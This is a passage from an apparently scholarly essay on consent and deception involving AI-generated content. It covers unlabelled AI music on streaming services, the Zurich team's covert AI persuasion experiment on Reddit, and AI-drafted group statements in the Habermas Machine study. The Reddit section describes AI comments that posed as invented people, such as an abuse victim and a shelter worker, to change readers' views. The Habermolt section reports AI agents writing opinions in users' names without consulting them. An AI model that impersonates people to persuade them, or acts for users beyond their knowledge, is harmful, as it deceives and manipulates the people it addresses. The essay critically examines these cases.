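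In their view, we should ask what the person seeking consent must disclose. Deception invalidates consent when it gives the deceiver illegitimate control over the decision. In their example, Yadira asks Dashawn for fifty dollars for refugee children but plans to keep the money. She knows what would change his mind and hides it, so she controls him as surely as if she had threatened him. Candace knows no more about the skis than Courtney does, so she doesn't control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent is valid. A person can also control a decision by staying silent, if the silence implies something false. For example, a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one has deceived the patient without lying.

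Lazenby and Gabriel (2017), in *Permissible secrets*, take an intermediate position. They hold that a person knows enough to consent if she has all the information she has a right to. She has a right to a fact if it is a deal-breaker for her, the other person has no sufficiently strong interest in keeping it private, he either knows it or is to blame for not knowing it, and she has not waived or forfeited her right. On this account, she may have no right to some information that matters to her.

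### One listener under the three accounts

Tess, an invented Spotify user, hears a Velvet Sundown song on Discover Weekly in June 2025. She likes it and lets it play. She would have skipped it if she had known that AI made it, because she wants her subscription to support musicians. It has not occurred to her that songs on Spotify might not be by people, so she has never asked Spotify whether they are.

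On Dougherty's account, the listener did not consent to that song. It does not matter that she never asked, because her agreement had an unspoken limit. Nor does it matter whether she read the profile. What the makers and Spotify knew affects only how much they are to blame.

Bromwich and Millum would look at what each party knew. The makers invented four musicians, which suggests that they expected listeners to care whether the musicians were real. If Tess read the profile and it reassured her, the makers controlled her decision. If she only heard the song, the answer depends on whether an unlabelled song on such a playlist implied human musicians, as it probably did for most people in June 2025.

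A harder problem is that Bromwich and Millum describe one person dealing with another, and require the deceiver to have reason to think that the fact would settle the other person's decision. Tess had told nobody that it would settle hers, and a streaming service knows only proportions, such as the 41% who would filter out AI music. Those proportions give the service a good reason to label AI songs, but it is less clear that it controls Tess by not labelling them.

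Under Lazenby and Gabriel's conditions, Tess had a right to be told by the makers that they used AI, unless they had a strong interest in secrecy. Wanting to make an artistic point or gain listeners hardly seems strong enough. A singer who used AI to replace a voice lost to illness might have a better claim to secrecy, since explaining the AI would mean explaining the illness. Spotify's responsibility depends on whether it was to blame for not knowing. Deezer's detector was already running in early 2025, so detection was possible. Deezer now licenses the technology to others, which makes a large service's ignorance harder to excuse.

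| Situation | Dougherty | Bromwich and Millum | Lazenby and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess believes the invented profile | Not valid | Not valid, if the makers had reason to think the truth would put her off | Not valid |
| The makers and the service know, and say nothing | Not valid | Not valid, if silence implies human musicians and they had reason to think the truth would put her off | Not valid, unless there is a strong reason for secrecy or she waived her right |
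| The service does not know | Not valid, but the service may be excused | Valid as far as the service is concerned | Valid as far as the service is concerned, unless it is to blame for not knowing |

Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue in *Not What I Agreed To* that in some cases of deception a person's consent is valid but does not cover what happened, and that conventions of meaning help to determine what it covers. Whether Tess's consent covers an AI song would then depend on what people ordinarily agree to when they play a recommended playlist. The song is covered if they agree to "songs you may like", but not if they agree to "songs by bands you may like".

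The discussion note *Consent and Deception* argues against Dougherty that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that some deceptions are much worse than others. This is surely right about music. Even Dougherty says that how serious it is to violate a right depends on how important the right is, and few people would consider hearing an unwanted song as serious as unwanted sex. A critic who calls each unlabelled stream a serious violation of consent is relying on an argument about people's bodies that is much weaker when applied to songs.

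The wrong to Tess is small, but it is more than annoyance. Streaming services generally divide a pool of royalties by number of plays, so her stream sends a little money to the makers of The Velvet Sundown and leaves slightly less for everyone else. Readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment who cared about writers' livelihoods could not help them by paying more, but Tess's choice does affect musicians, in the opposite way to what she wants.

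### Noti-Victor's case for telling buyers

The legal scholar Jacob Noti-Victor thinks the harm is serious enough to justify a response from industry or regulators. His article *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (2025), which covers art, books, film and music, begins with why producers might hide their use of AI. Audiences often react badly, as Marvel found in 2023 when a director revealed that AI had generated the opening credits of the series *Secret Invasion*. And because American copyright law protects only what humans create, a company that admits a machine wrote a song may be unable to stop others from copying it.

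Noti-Victor then asks why a buyer who enjoys the work should care how it was made. He draws on the legal scholar Douglas Kysar, whose article *Preferences for Processes* (2004) examined how strongly consumers can care about the way a product was made, as the shoppers in Viljoen's examples care about child labour. A provenance preference is a process preference about creative work. Regulators have often treated facts about process as less relevant than facts about the product, and Kysar argued that they should take process preferences more seriously.

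Noti-Victor finds three kinds of preference among audiences. Some people object on ethical grounds to AI replacing human labour. Others feel that a human origin gives a work an authenticity that machine-made work lacks. Fans are also attached to particular artists, and imitations of those artists' voices exploit that attachment. Because audiences have these preferences and expect to be told when AI made a work, he regards hiding AI authorship as "a kind of deception" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*).

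Listeners' preferences about how songs are made do not alone establish that unlabelled AI songs deceive them, because a missing label deceives a listener only if she takes it to mean that the song has a human author. Deezer's 74% figure provides much of the evidence this argument needs, at least for music in 2026.

Noti-Victor also accepts that the law need not respect every preference, so he adds an argument about what art does for a society. He argues that reading and listening are social activities in which people define themselves, develop empathy and engage in politics by encountering other minds. This depends on the author and the audience sharing the experience of being human. If audiences cannot tell which works have a human author, they can treat every work only as entertainment. He does not think AI art is immoral, and expects people to enjoy some of it, but he wants them to choose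 the terms on which they engage with it.

The claim about politics is plausible for some songs. Suppose Tess hears a ballad about a town that lost its steelworks. She takes it as one citizen's account of what the closure was like, and it changes how she thinks about industrial policy. If a model generated the song from a prompt asking for something sad about steel, no citizen gave that account, and she has learned less than she thinks about her fellow citizens. If this happens often, she may also start to discount ballads by people who did lose their jobs.

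But the argument applies unevenly. Someone who plays instrumental music to fall asleep is not taking part in a democratic conversation, whether a person or AI made the music. A former steelworker who cannot sing might also use AI to turn his own story into a song, and listeners would then still be hearing from a fellow citizen. Noti-Victor allows for this by distinguishing AI that does the central creative work from AI that only assists. The Velvet Sundown's makers claimed "human creative direction", which shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply that distinction. Noti-Victor's argument is also theoretical, since nobody has measured whether hidden AI songs make people less engaged in politics. The effect of a few per cent of streams is probably slight so far.

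### The ghostwriter objection

Politicians and celebrities have long published memoirs secretly written by somebody else, and American law does not require them to tell the public. If a reader of such a memoir has no complaint, it is hard to see why Tess should have one.

Noti-Victor answers that a ghostwriter is a person, so even if the reader is wrong about who wrote the words, author and reader still share what he thinks gives art its social value. He also cites growing evidence that consumers regard undisclosed AI authorship as deceptive.

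His answer works well for someone who simply wants a human author, but not for a fan who wants to hear from one particular person, because a ghostwriter frustrates her wish as fully as a machine does. Readers sometimes object to ghostwriting for this reason. When the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a novel in 2023 that she had written with a ghostwriter, one reader told her "You should be ashamed", according to Fortune (2026). So people tolerate ghostwriting less than the objection assumes, and consistency might require more openness about ghostwriters rather than less about AI.

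The tolerance that does exist probably comes from familiarity. Literary Hub's *Ghost Writing* describes a public that is comfortable with "not knowing, or not asking" how some texts came about. Many people who buy a footballer's memoir suspect that he had help, so his name on the cover does not mislead them much. Dougherty makes a similar point about a bar where nobody ever tells the truth, so the regulars believe none of the flattery. But he adds that being common does not make fraud consensual. A newcomer who believes the flattery is still deceived, and so is a reader who believes the footballer wrote every word.

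The same will apply to AI music as people get used to it. Once everybody suspects that any unlabelled song may be AI-made, the lack of a label will no longer imply a human author, and it will deceive fewer listeners. But listeners will have lost the ability to tell what they are supporting, and will have come to expect this without agreeing to it.

### Listeners who never ask

A defender could say that Tess accepted not knowing who made the song because she never asked. This argument has some merit, since people who put on a playlist called "Calm Piano" seldom read the credits, and a person who really cared about human musicians could look up the names. Dougherty himself says that someone with a very unusual requirement, such as sleeping only with people born under Pisces, may have to mention it instead of expecting others to ask.

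About four in ten users would act on this preference, so it is not unusual in that way. Asking is also harder than it sounds. If Tess had looked up The Velvet Sundown in June 2025, she would have found the four invented musicians. Viljoen notes that contract law in many places puts the duty to disclose a hidden defect on whoever can discover it most easily. The maker of a song already knows how it was made, while a listener would have to run a detector on every track.

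A more basic problem with treating her silence as a waiver is that a person can give up a right to information only if she realises there is something to be told, and most users believe there is not. The defence is stronger for listeners who know that AI songs are common and still do not care to check. Their number is presumably growing, and they have accepted not knowing in much the same sense as the footballer's readers.

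Deezer's planned switch would let users decide, so the service wouldn't have to guess. If a user knows about the switch and leaves it off, a service can fairly cite her decision, especially since the labels remain visible and she can change her mind later. But her decision would show only that she is willing to have AI songs in her search results. Some people will leave the switch off because they like the songs, and others because they never open the settings.

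## The secret AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a discussion forum on Reddit, had more reason than Tess to expect human-made content. The forum's rules banned bots and undisclosed AI text, while Spotify never promised Tess that people had made all the songs on her playlists. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum to test how well language models could change people's minds.

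The forum has nearly four million members. They post opinions they are willing to reconsider, and other members reply with counterarguments. Someone who modifies her view because of a reply awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

### What the team posted

The team launched 34 accounts, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Within two weeks, Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. The other 13 kept posting, making about 10 to 15 comments a day between them. The forum's moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder, an AI news site, puts it at 1,783.

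Language models wrote the comments, and a researcher read each one before posting it. Many were written in the voice of an invented person. The examples in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a man who described being a victim of statutory rape at 15, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. It found that 43% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and 65% appealed to personal experience. A language model classified the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked samples of its work.

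For some posts, the team also had a model guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last hundred posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, in which the team told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though the users had done neither.

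The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which it later withdrew, reports how often each kind of comment earned a delta.

| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, given the post and the poster's guessed traits | 18.0% |
| AI, given only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained further on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Forum members, replying directly to a post | 2.7% |

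The first of these rates would put the AI ahead of about 98% of the forum's most successful persuaders. But guessing people's traits made almost no difference. The uncertainty ranges for the first two rows are nearly the same, at 13% to 25% and 12% to 23%. The worst intrusion on privacy therefore gained very little, though the team could not have known that in advance.

The draft's rates cover only 478 of 1,061 posts, because the team left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum. The Decoder's totals, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a rate of about 8%. This rougher measure is still well above the members' rate.

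A more serious weakness is that the team never compared comments in which the AI invented a life story with comments in which it did not. The draft therefore cannot show how much of the AI's persuasiveness came from good arguments and how much came from lying about who was speaking.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked why it mattered that an AI had written the posts, since the words had the effect and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. This is a good question about posts that only make an argument. Suppose Owen, an invented member, posts that domestic violence services ignore men. If a reply points out a mistake in his statistics, he can check it without knowing who wrote it. But if the reply says that the writer works at a shelter and has seen otherwise, it offers him testimony,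 which is worthless if no such person exists. A human could have told him the same lie and would have wronged him too. If Owen awards the reply a delta for changing his view, the delta shows that it persuaded him while he believed a shelter worker had written it.

### Complaints, a warning and an apology

The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to stop the team from publishing. The university answered that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

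Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The company banned the accounts. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team then offered members a "full and deeply felt apology", promised not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data.

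The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice was that the team should justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, by University of Melbourne academics in Pursuit, the team went beyond the values-based arguments that the committee had approved. The university later told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the experiment started and that the researchers were responsible. Their draft nevertheless cites the committee's approval.

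### The case for keeping members in the dark

The team argued that telling members about the experiment would have ruined it. In its view, experiments with paid volunteers who know they are being studied cannot show how people react when they do not suspect an attempt to persuade them. It also argued that people who use AI to spread propaganda will not ask permission either, so the public needs to know what such propaganda could achieve. The team added that it had checked every comment for harm, and that posters on this forum had asked for arguments against their views.

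Later research partly supports the point about realism. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Artificial settings can evidently give misleading results, though in this case they exaggerated the danger.

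The checks for harm are harder to defend. A researcher read and approved the comment by the supposed rape victim, so the team cannot have counted false testimony about abuse as harmful. Posters were also not asking for made-up testimony when they asked for arguments.

### When researchers may deceive people

Researchers do not always need consent beforehand. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what an ethics committee should check before waiving consent. The study should carry only the kind of risk people face in daily life, there should be no other scientific way to answer the question, and the answer should be worth having. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what they did and why, and let them withdraw their data.

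Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. The university disagreed, and it may be right that few members suffered lasting distress. Critics' evidence of harm is mostly members' anger and loss of trust. But a committee has to judge risk in advance, and nobody could have known who would read an invented account of rape, or in what state of mind.

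Whether the experiment could have been done with consent depends on the question it was meant to answer. Researchers can use volunteers to compare AI with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to text conversations without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. Participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also consented, and were told afterwards whether their persuader had been a person or an AI. But volunteers cannot show whether members of an ordinary forum would notice bots among them, and the Zurich team had no obvious substitute for testing that. The team reported that members never raised concerns about AI. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward.

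The experiment may also have failed Hurst's condition about worthwhile knowledge. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that its scientific quality was "more than dubious", adding that "bad science is bad ethics". The experiment did not compare honest speakers with invented ones, which supports his judgement, because anyone defending a forum against propaganda would want to know which of the two persuades people.

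The moderators told members about the experiment 40 days after hearing of it. The team abandoned all the data, which went further than letting individuals withdraw, but it did so only after the protests. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a proper debriefing, but she admits that she might not have foreseen the invented identities.

### Whether members had agreed, or would have

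People can agree to be deceived without learning the details, as volunteers in a drug trial do. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment close to this kind of authorised deception. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form included a warning that some information might not be accurate. Those who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory received corrections before they left.

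Accepting the risk of being deceived is different from permitting it. A defender of the Zurich team could argue that members had authorised deception too by joining, since they had invited strangers to change their minds on a site where anyone can lie about who they are. But a cyclist who locks her bicycle outside a station knows it might be stolen, and she has not given anyone permission to take it. The members also had a rule against exactly what the team did, so it is hard to read their silence as permission.

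Another Retraction Watch reader, borrowing from the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggests that the team could have asked for permission in general terms. A government cannot publish its war plans, but citizens can agree that it may keep such plans secret. In the same way, the team could have asked members to let researchers sometimes post undisclosed AI comments and reveal them later. Members would then have been more suspicious for a while, which would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic. The reader suspects that most members would have refused.

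A different defence is hypothetical consent, which justifies a surgeon in operating on an unconscious stranger. Nobody can ask the patient, but she would presumably agree if she could speak, and nothing suggests that she would refuse. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators, as it showed by contacting them in March. The forum's rule suggested that they would refuse, and they later confirmed that "we would have declined", but expecting a refusal is no excuse for not asking. The team called prior consent "impractical", which may be true of asking every poster individually but not of writing to the moderators.

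The defender might instead mean that reasonable members should have agreed to the experiment, given the threat from hostile bots. That may be true, but the team should then have made that argument to the members, and any who rejected it would still have refused consent, even if the argument was good.

### Breaking a rule that a community made for itself

The tests so far cover only what the team owed to each person, which leaves out part of the wrong. If Owen and every other poster had privately signed up to receive AI replies, the team would have had the consent of everyone it was trying to persuade. Other members would still have read the replies and taken them for human, and the team would still have broken the forum's rule. Owen could not have excused the team from that rule, because he shares it with all the forum's members. Without such a rule, the team could still have wronged Owen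 by lying to him, but it would not have overridden a decision about what kind of place the forum should be.

Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he had valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". MacGregor can decide never to post AI text, but he gets a human forum only if others don't post it either. In the same way, the residents of the town in the earlier example can keep their square free of cars only by deciding together.

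The team also benefited from everyone else following the rule it was breaking. Members assumed that people were writing to them partly because of that rule, and the experiment was realistic only because they made that assumption.

Sprumont makes a similar distinction, objecting both to the deception and to "willfully breaking the rules" on which a community had built its trust. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias argue that the researchers failed the forum itself, as well as the people they may have manipulated and the marginalised groups they impersonated. Gilbert has also asked whether members will still trust that they are not arguing with bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. A loss of trust would make the wrong worse, but the team would have overridden the members'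 rule even if their trust had survived.

The team was not acting for the members' own good, so its conduct does not meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. It comes closer to Shiffrin's account. The team admitted breaking the rule but thought the topic so important that it was "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". It substituted its own judgement for the members' about whether their forum should be used for an experiment, which was theirs to decide.

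### Whether moderators' rules deserve this respect

A sceptic could reply that this gives far too much weight to rules set by a few volunteers. Members do not usually elect a forum's moderators, and may never have discussed the ban on AI. Wikipedia's editors debate their rules on machine-written text in public, so they have a much better case for calling those rules a collective decision.

But the ban was public, and members who disliked it could leave. That gave them less say than a vote would, but far more than the researchers gave them, since members could not object to an experiment they did not know about or leave the forum to avoid it. Even if the moderators' authority over the forum is doubtful, the researchers had none. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers seek before they study the pupils. Pupils do not elect the administration,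 but that does not entitle a stranger to experiment on them without its permission.

The sceptic is right that the moderators' permission would not have resolved every objection. If the moderators had secretly let the bots in, members would have had a complaint against the moderators as well. Some groups' rules also deserve no respect. A reporter who joins a forum of fraudsters under a false name does nothing wrong by ignoring its ban on reporters, because the ban protects people who are cheating others. That exception does not cover a debating forum that bans undisclosed AI, because the forum is not cheating anyone.

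### What changed afterwards

The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that research guidelines usually emphasise individual consent, and suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with the community and forbid impersonation in places where people deliberate.

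Such guidelines will do little if researchers never seek a review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Reading public posts is much less intrusive than answering them with bots, but it can upset people too. The same article describes a paper based on Reddit posts, which its authors retracted after the community they had studied complained.

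Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection because of the experiment. In May 2025, Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the company was also doing more to verify that users are human. By November 2026, Reddit was asking for proof only from accounts it already suspected were bots, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). This spares most users the check, which matters on a site where many people want to stay anonymous. It also means that an AI account that arouses no suspicion is never checked.

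## AI-drafted group statements in the Habermas Machine study

Volunteers in a Google DeepMind study agreed to let a language model write on their behalf, whereas members of r/changemyview had received undisclosed AI comments despite banning them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could read the opinions of a small group and draft a statement that its members would endorse. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Group members preferred its statements to a human mediator's somewhat more than half the time.

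### How the machine arrives at a statement

Groups usually had five members, all adults living in the United Kingdom. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about fifteen minutes on each.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts sixteen candidate statements for the group.
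3. A second, smaller model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the sixteen drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine does this several times, and the members then rank the winning drafts themselves to choose one.
5. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement.
6. The machine drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms. Members rank these too, and finally choose between the best early statement and the best revised one.

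The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on how earlier participants had ranked statements. The machine is therefore designed to produce text that people will endorse.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. Suppose three members want a lower voting age and two do not, and the drafts include three nearly identical statements in favour and one against. If each member voted for only one draft, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, each statement in favour beats the one against by three to two.

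### What members knew and what they preferred

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. The mediators received instructions and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best, but they were not professionals. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This test did not include the round of criticism.

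The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but members still agreed with them more when the analysis controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, or on whether they included the minority's view.

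Tessler and colleagues say that participants knew an algorithm generated the group statements. They do not say in their main article whether the statements were labeled by source when members compared the machine's with a mediator's. If the statements were unlabeled, the 56% is a result about wording, like the results of the blind tests of prose. If they were labeled, members chose the machine's text despite any dislike of its source, which would be stronger evidence that they accepted it. Either way, participants had agreed to take part in a procedure that used a machine.

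In three large experiments, members preferred the statement revised after the round of criticism to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. Members' opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. However, opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due more to the mediation than to the use of AI.

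The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

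### Why this preference tells us more than a stream

Members of these groups had to read a statement and say how far they agreed with it, whereas Tess's stream showed only that she did not mind a song enough to skip it. Nobody is better placed than a member to judge whether a statement expresses her own opinion. In two thirds of rounds, members said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written. They knew that a machine had drafted the statement, so a false belief about authorship does not explain their answer.

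A preference for a human author may also matter less for a group statement than for a novel, because the statement is supposed to express the members' views. A mediator who put her own opinions into it would be doing the job badly. The outside panel thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own opinion.

Members could also object to a statement and see a revised version. The revisions responded to objectors in particular. People in the minority made up 29% of members on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

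But a member can judge only whether a statement reflects her own opinion. In the main procedure, members did not read one another's paragraphs, so each had to trust the machine to be fair to the other four. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method, and that its apparent objectivity may have influenced their judgements. If someone agrees to use a machine believing that it has no leanings, and would refuse if she knew otherwise, her consent is not fully informed.

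Members also had limited power to refuse. They could give a statement the lowest rating, but in the main procedure only the machine could write statements. The result also had no consequences, and people may accept wording in a paid study that they would fight over in a law.

Chris Summerfield, one of the researchers, told reporters that he would like political leaders to use the tool to get "a better sense of what people ... really think", according to the Taipei Times (2024). The study supports the more modest conclusion that members were willing to endorse certain statements after a procedure that had changed some of their minds. An official who reported that 51% of people favoured easier asylum rules would also need to say that 39% did before the machine drafted any statements.

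### Influence through drafting

Whoever drafts a statement decides which compromises the members will consider. An online explainer, *habermas machine*, describes a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement was mainly against it and suggested that the government should encourage voting by other means, an idea none of the participants had raised. A group that adopts a model's proposal in this way is doing more than identifying what its members already agreed on. A good human mediator might have suggested the same thing, and the members may have been glad of it.

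Tessler and colleagues checked for slant by using software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "yes" to "no". They found that 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the group members' opinions. They also found no sign that people moved towards an answer because the machine's statements had leaned that way. These results make crude political bias less likely. They are weak evidence against the kind of influence in the voting example, because a proposal to encourage turnout would probably fall somewhere between "yes" and "no" even if no member had thought of it.

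Human mediators and committee chairs have this power too, but a thousand human mediators would probably lean in different directions, while a single model that drafted for a thousand groups could push all of them the same way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the original system did nothing to ensure varied drafts beyond preventing exact duplicates. They add that the predicting model may misjudge people who do not write in standard English, and suggest letting members see and correct its predictions.

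Their plan for larger groups makes drafting more of a concern. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine those statements in clusters of ten, and combine the ten results into a final statement. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which makes this better than feeding a thousand opinions into a model at once. But a resident who had approved her own table's statement would be two drafts away from the final one, and would find it harder to tell what had happened to her objection.

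Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the whole design. Participants write and rate opinions alone and never have to answer one another. Even the questions came from a language model, though the researchers vetted them. He thinks the design gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation and puts too much value on agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

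An advantage of private mediation is that people may tell a mediator things they would not tell their opponents. But if it replaces all direct argument, group members miss the chance to persuade one another and may learn about their neighbours' views only from the machine's summary. This matters more when a group is deciding what kind of town to live in than when it needs wording for an agreement.

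### Later tools and how much they leave to people

Some newer systems give AI a larger role. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that learns her views in an interview. The agent can then join discussions without her, write an opinion in her name, propose statements and rank them. She can edit or withdraw any of this later, and she gets a weekly email prompting her to review something the agent has done. But she may not know about most of the discussions it joins.

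Participants in the Habermas Machine study at least read the group statement before being counted as agreeing with it. On Habermolt, agents sometimes wrote opinions without consulting their users. These opinions were more alike (an average similarity of 0.745) than opinions on the same topic that agents wrote after interviewing their users about it (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that the model's own tendencies were replacing some of what users thought.

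Rewriting can also bother the people it is meant to help. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups in which an AI paraphrased minority members' private messages to hide who wrote them. More messages came in, but the minority members were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up. Others discounted the messages as AI-generated, so the people who wrote them got no credit.

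Other designs leave the writing to people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in which some participants reflected on their views with a chatbot before joining a group discussion. The quality of their discussions was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that did not reflect beforehand, and 0.27 higher than in groups whose members reflected unaided. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that looks for arguments nobody has mentioned and asks participants if they have considered them. The bot widened the discussion even when people knew it was an AI. Neither tool drafts a position for the group to endorse, so both avoid much of the objection to machine drafting.

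Governments already use AI to summarise what the public tells them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes tools that sort thousands of comments into themes, including in Engaged California, a state programme that first asked residents about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. It credits these tools with preserving minority positions that would otherwise disappear. This is useful because officials cannot easily read thousands of comments closely. But people are less likely to notice that their views have been misrepresented in a summary of thousands of comments than in a statement written for their group of five.

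### Whether people would accept a machine if asked

Participants in the Habermas Machine study had signed up for paid research, so their agreement does not show that the public would give a machine the same job. In a survey experiment, a representative sample of 1,850 Germans read descriptions of identical deliberative tasks, run either by AI or by people. They were less willing to join the discussions run by AI and expected them to be worse. The gap was smaller among people who thought AI was good for society.

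Most of those Germans were presumably judging something they had never tried, and some might change their minds after a good session. An organiser could fairly invite them to try one, but could not use the approval of those who came as evidence about those who stayed away. Suppose a town invites a hundred residents to discuss its market square, and forty refuse because a machine will write the statement. If 90% of the others endorse the result, 54 of the hundred residents support it, and nobody has asked the forty who refused.

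If the organiser called the machine a "facilitator" and said no more about it, he would be hiding a fact that would have kept some residents away. More people would come, and the statement might be just as good, but he could no longer say that the residents had agreed to the procedure. That agreement is the main reason to take their endorsement more seriously than a play on a streaming service.

Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may object on principle to a computer generating political ideas. That objection would still apply even if people rated the computer's statements highly.

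### What labels change in political argument

People's dislike of AI authors does not necessarily make AI arguments less persuasive. In 2023, the political scientists Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling had judges compare arguments about American politics written by a language model with ones written by ordinary people. The judges found the model's arguments at least as convincing, but preferred the human ones when they knew who wrote each one.

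*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in people's views instead of which argument they preferred. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference.

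The difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points, but within the margin of error, the label could have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points, a little under a fifth of the average effect. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence, which readers can weigh without knowing the author. An AI label might reduce the persuasiveness of an invented life story, like those the Zurich team posted on Reddit, by much more.

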